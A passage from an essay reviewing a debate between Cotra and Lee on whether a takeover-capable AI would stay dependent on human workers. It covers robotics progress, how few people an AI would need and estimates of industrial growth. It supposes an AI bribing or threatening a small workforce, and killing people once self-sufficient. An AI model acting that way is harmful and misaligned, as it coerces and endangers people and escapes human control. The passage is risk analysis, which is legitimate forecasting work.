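People in this debate have so far assumed that robots will be made of metal and plastic. Lee suspects that such robots may never match the human hand at some tasks, because living tissue repairs itself. He says that aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch.

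Cotra uses the same fact to suggest a possible short cut, similar to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that designs proteins. Very capable AI systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research, which might produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as bacteria do.

Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Bacteria show that small self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone can make one that computes like a chip or obeys instructions. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, which explains part of the gap between the two forecasts.

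### How few people would be enough?

An AI might stop needing most people long before it can do without people entirely. Cotra describes workers with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces so that an expert AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people can, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

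Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers would still be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the physical work while a few thousand people filled the gaps. Lee first guesses tens of millions of people, and later says it could be millions or hundreds of millions. He argues that robots may do 99 per cent of many jobs, but that somebody has to be there for the last 1 per cent, whether in a crawl space full of cables or at a particular mine in Chile.

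An example with made-up numbers shows why location matters. Suppose that 30 million people now do the work that AI depends on, and that robots take over 99 per cent of it. The remaining work would need 300,000 people if they could always be in the right place at the right time. But if the work were spread over 100,000 sites and each site needed ten people to cover every shift and skill, the total would be a million. To need only a few thousand people, an AI would have to close most of the sites or make the robots at them almost completely reliable.

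The number of people an AI needs matters for both the survival and the shutdown versions of the objection. The fewer it needs, the less its dependence protects everyone else. An AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or threaten them into working for it. Each member of such a small group would have more power to disrupt the AI by refusing to work, but the AI could also watch each of them more closely.

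In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages in the automation of any industry:

- Adequacy: without people, the machines can just about keep producing something. At present, if nobody could do farm work, the tractors would stand still and output would fall by 100 per cent.
- Parity: removing the AI systems would slow the industry more than removing the people.
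- Supremacy: removing the people would increase productivity. Chess is already like this, because a human partner has nothing to add to the best programs.

She applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power stations. She thinks research is close to adequacy and could go from there to supremacy in about three years. Production would follow as companies put AI in more places and built enough robots for it to control.

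Adequacy in production is close to bare self-sufficiency. The gap between adequacy and supremacy matters for the niche objection because, during that period, an AI could survive without people but would lose a great deal of output by killing them. Outsiders might not know when the period had begun, since no company would test for it by handing its work over to machines that could barely do it. Cotra expects a time when AI does most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and it is unclear whether AI could replace them.

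### Could automated industry grow quickly?

Lee's long forecast relies on physical industry growing slowly. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, argues that industry would grow faster once AI and robots could do all physical work. At present, a company that builds another factory has to find people to staff it. If robots could do that work, factories could make the robots needed to staff more factories, which could then make more robots.

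The paper estimates how long physical capital would take to double for the first time by comparing manufacturers' capital with their annual output. In 2022, American manufacturers had physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value they added that year. If all of that value went into new factories and machines, capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. A second estimate, based on how soon a robot would pay for its own construction, is also about a year. The paper concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would take on the order of a few years. After that, robots would get cheaper and better as factories made more of them, and growth would accelerate.

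The paper's upper limit comes from biology. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so machines with some intelligence might eventually do the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same comparison but adds that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission. Flies also start with ripe fruit, whereas a self-copying factory would have to mine and refine its own materials. The biological figures show what is physically possible but are little help in predicting the first ten years.

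Binder gives the most detailed estimate. He takes US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces human workers with robots and chips, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces and lacks the workers to staff extra factories.

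Binder expects total production to take several years to double after the arrival of AI that can do all human mental work, so the rapid growth he predicts would come later. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He assumes that such AI exists and says nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Someone could therefore accept all his arithmetic and still agree with Lee about the date.

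Several economists expect bottlenecks to slow this growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine how tasks not yet automated act as weak links, much as the slow parts of a project do under Amdahl's law. Growth eventually explodes in their main projection, but AI raises output by only about 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. They warn that the numbers in this draft will change. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which concentrates on physical tasks, finds that human labour can persist if computing power is limited and some essential tasks need a very large amount of it to automate. If computing power can grow without limit, human labour is certain to persist only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of it. The model assumes that physical bottlenecks exist, so it isn't evidence that they do.

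Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the tasks that machines can't. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer about growth, but an economy twenty times as large as today's that still relied on people for 5 per cent of its tasks would stop if they all died. Fast growth therefore counts mainly against the ceiling version of the objection, and the survival version could still hold for as long as one essential job required a person.

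Raw materials could be another limit. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of Binder's argument, calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. That is an extreme case, since miners would use up richer deposits first and manufacturers would look for substitutes. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth.

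Politics could also prevent the expansion. Binder thinks at least one country would allow it because the profits and military advantage would be so large. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast episode with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that such an expansion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables describe what the machines could do if owners, governments and voters all let them.

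### What would change their minds?

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence to look for over the next two or three years. Both want to know how many humanoid robots factories make and how well the robots work. Cotra would also like to see a graph of progress in robot hands, and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Otherwise, it would be knowledge. She would also expect forecasts to put the robot route further off if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

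Lee would pay particular attention to price and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest to him that he was wrong. The six-month doubling looks like such a rise, but companies that buy a robot for publicity don't need it to last. Repeat orders from factories that have worn out their first robots would be much better evidence.

If specialised machines spread quickly through mines, power stations and chip factories while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, since machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping an essential role, because a specialised robot usually has a person nearby to bring it parts or fix it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire someone for the rest.

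Counting the people AI still needs could settle this disagreement. Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, work out which tasks people still do, and estimate how many of those people could vanish without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts that figure. Her forecast would look more plausible if the number fell steadily towards the thousands, even if humanoids were still rare. If it levelled off in the millions, that would be good evidence for Lee that the last few per cent of the work was the hard part.
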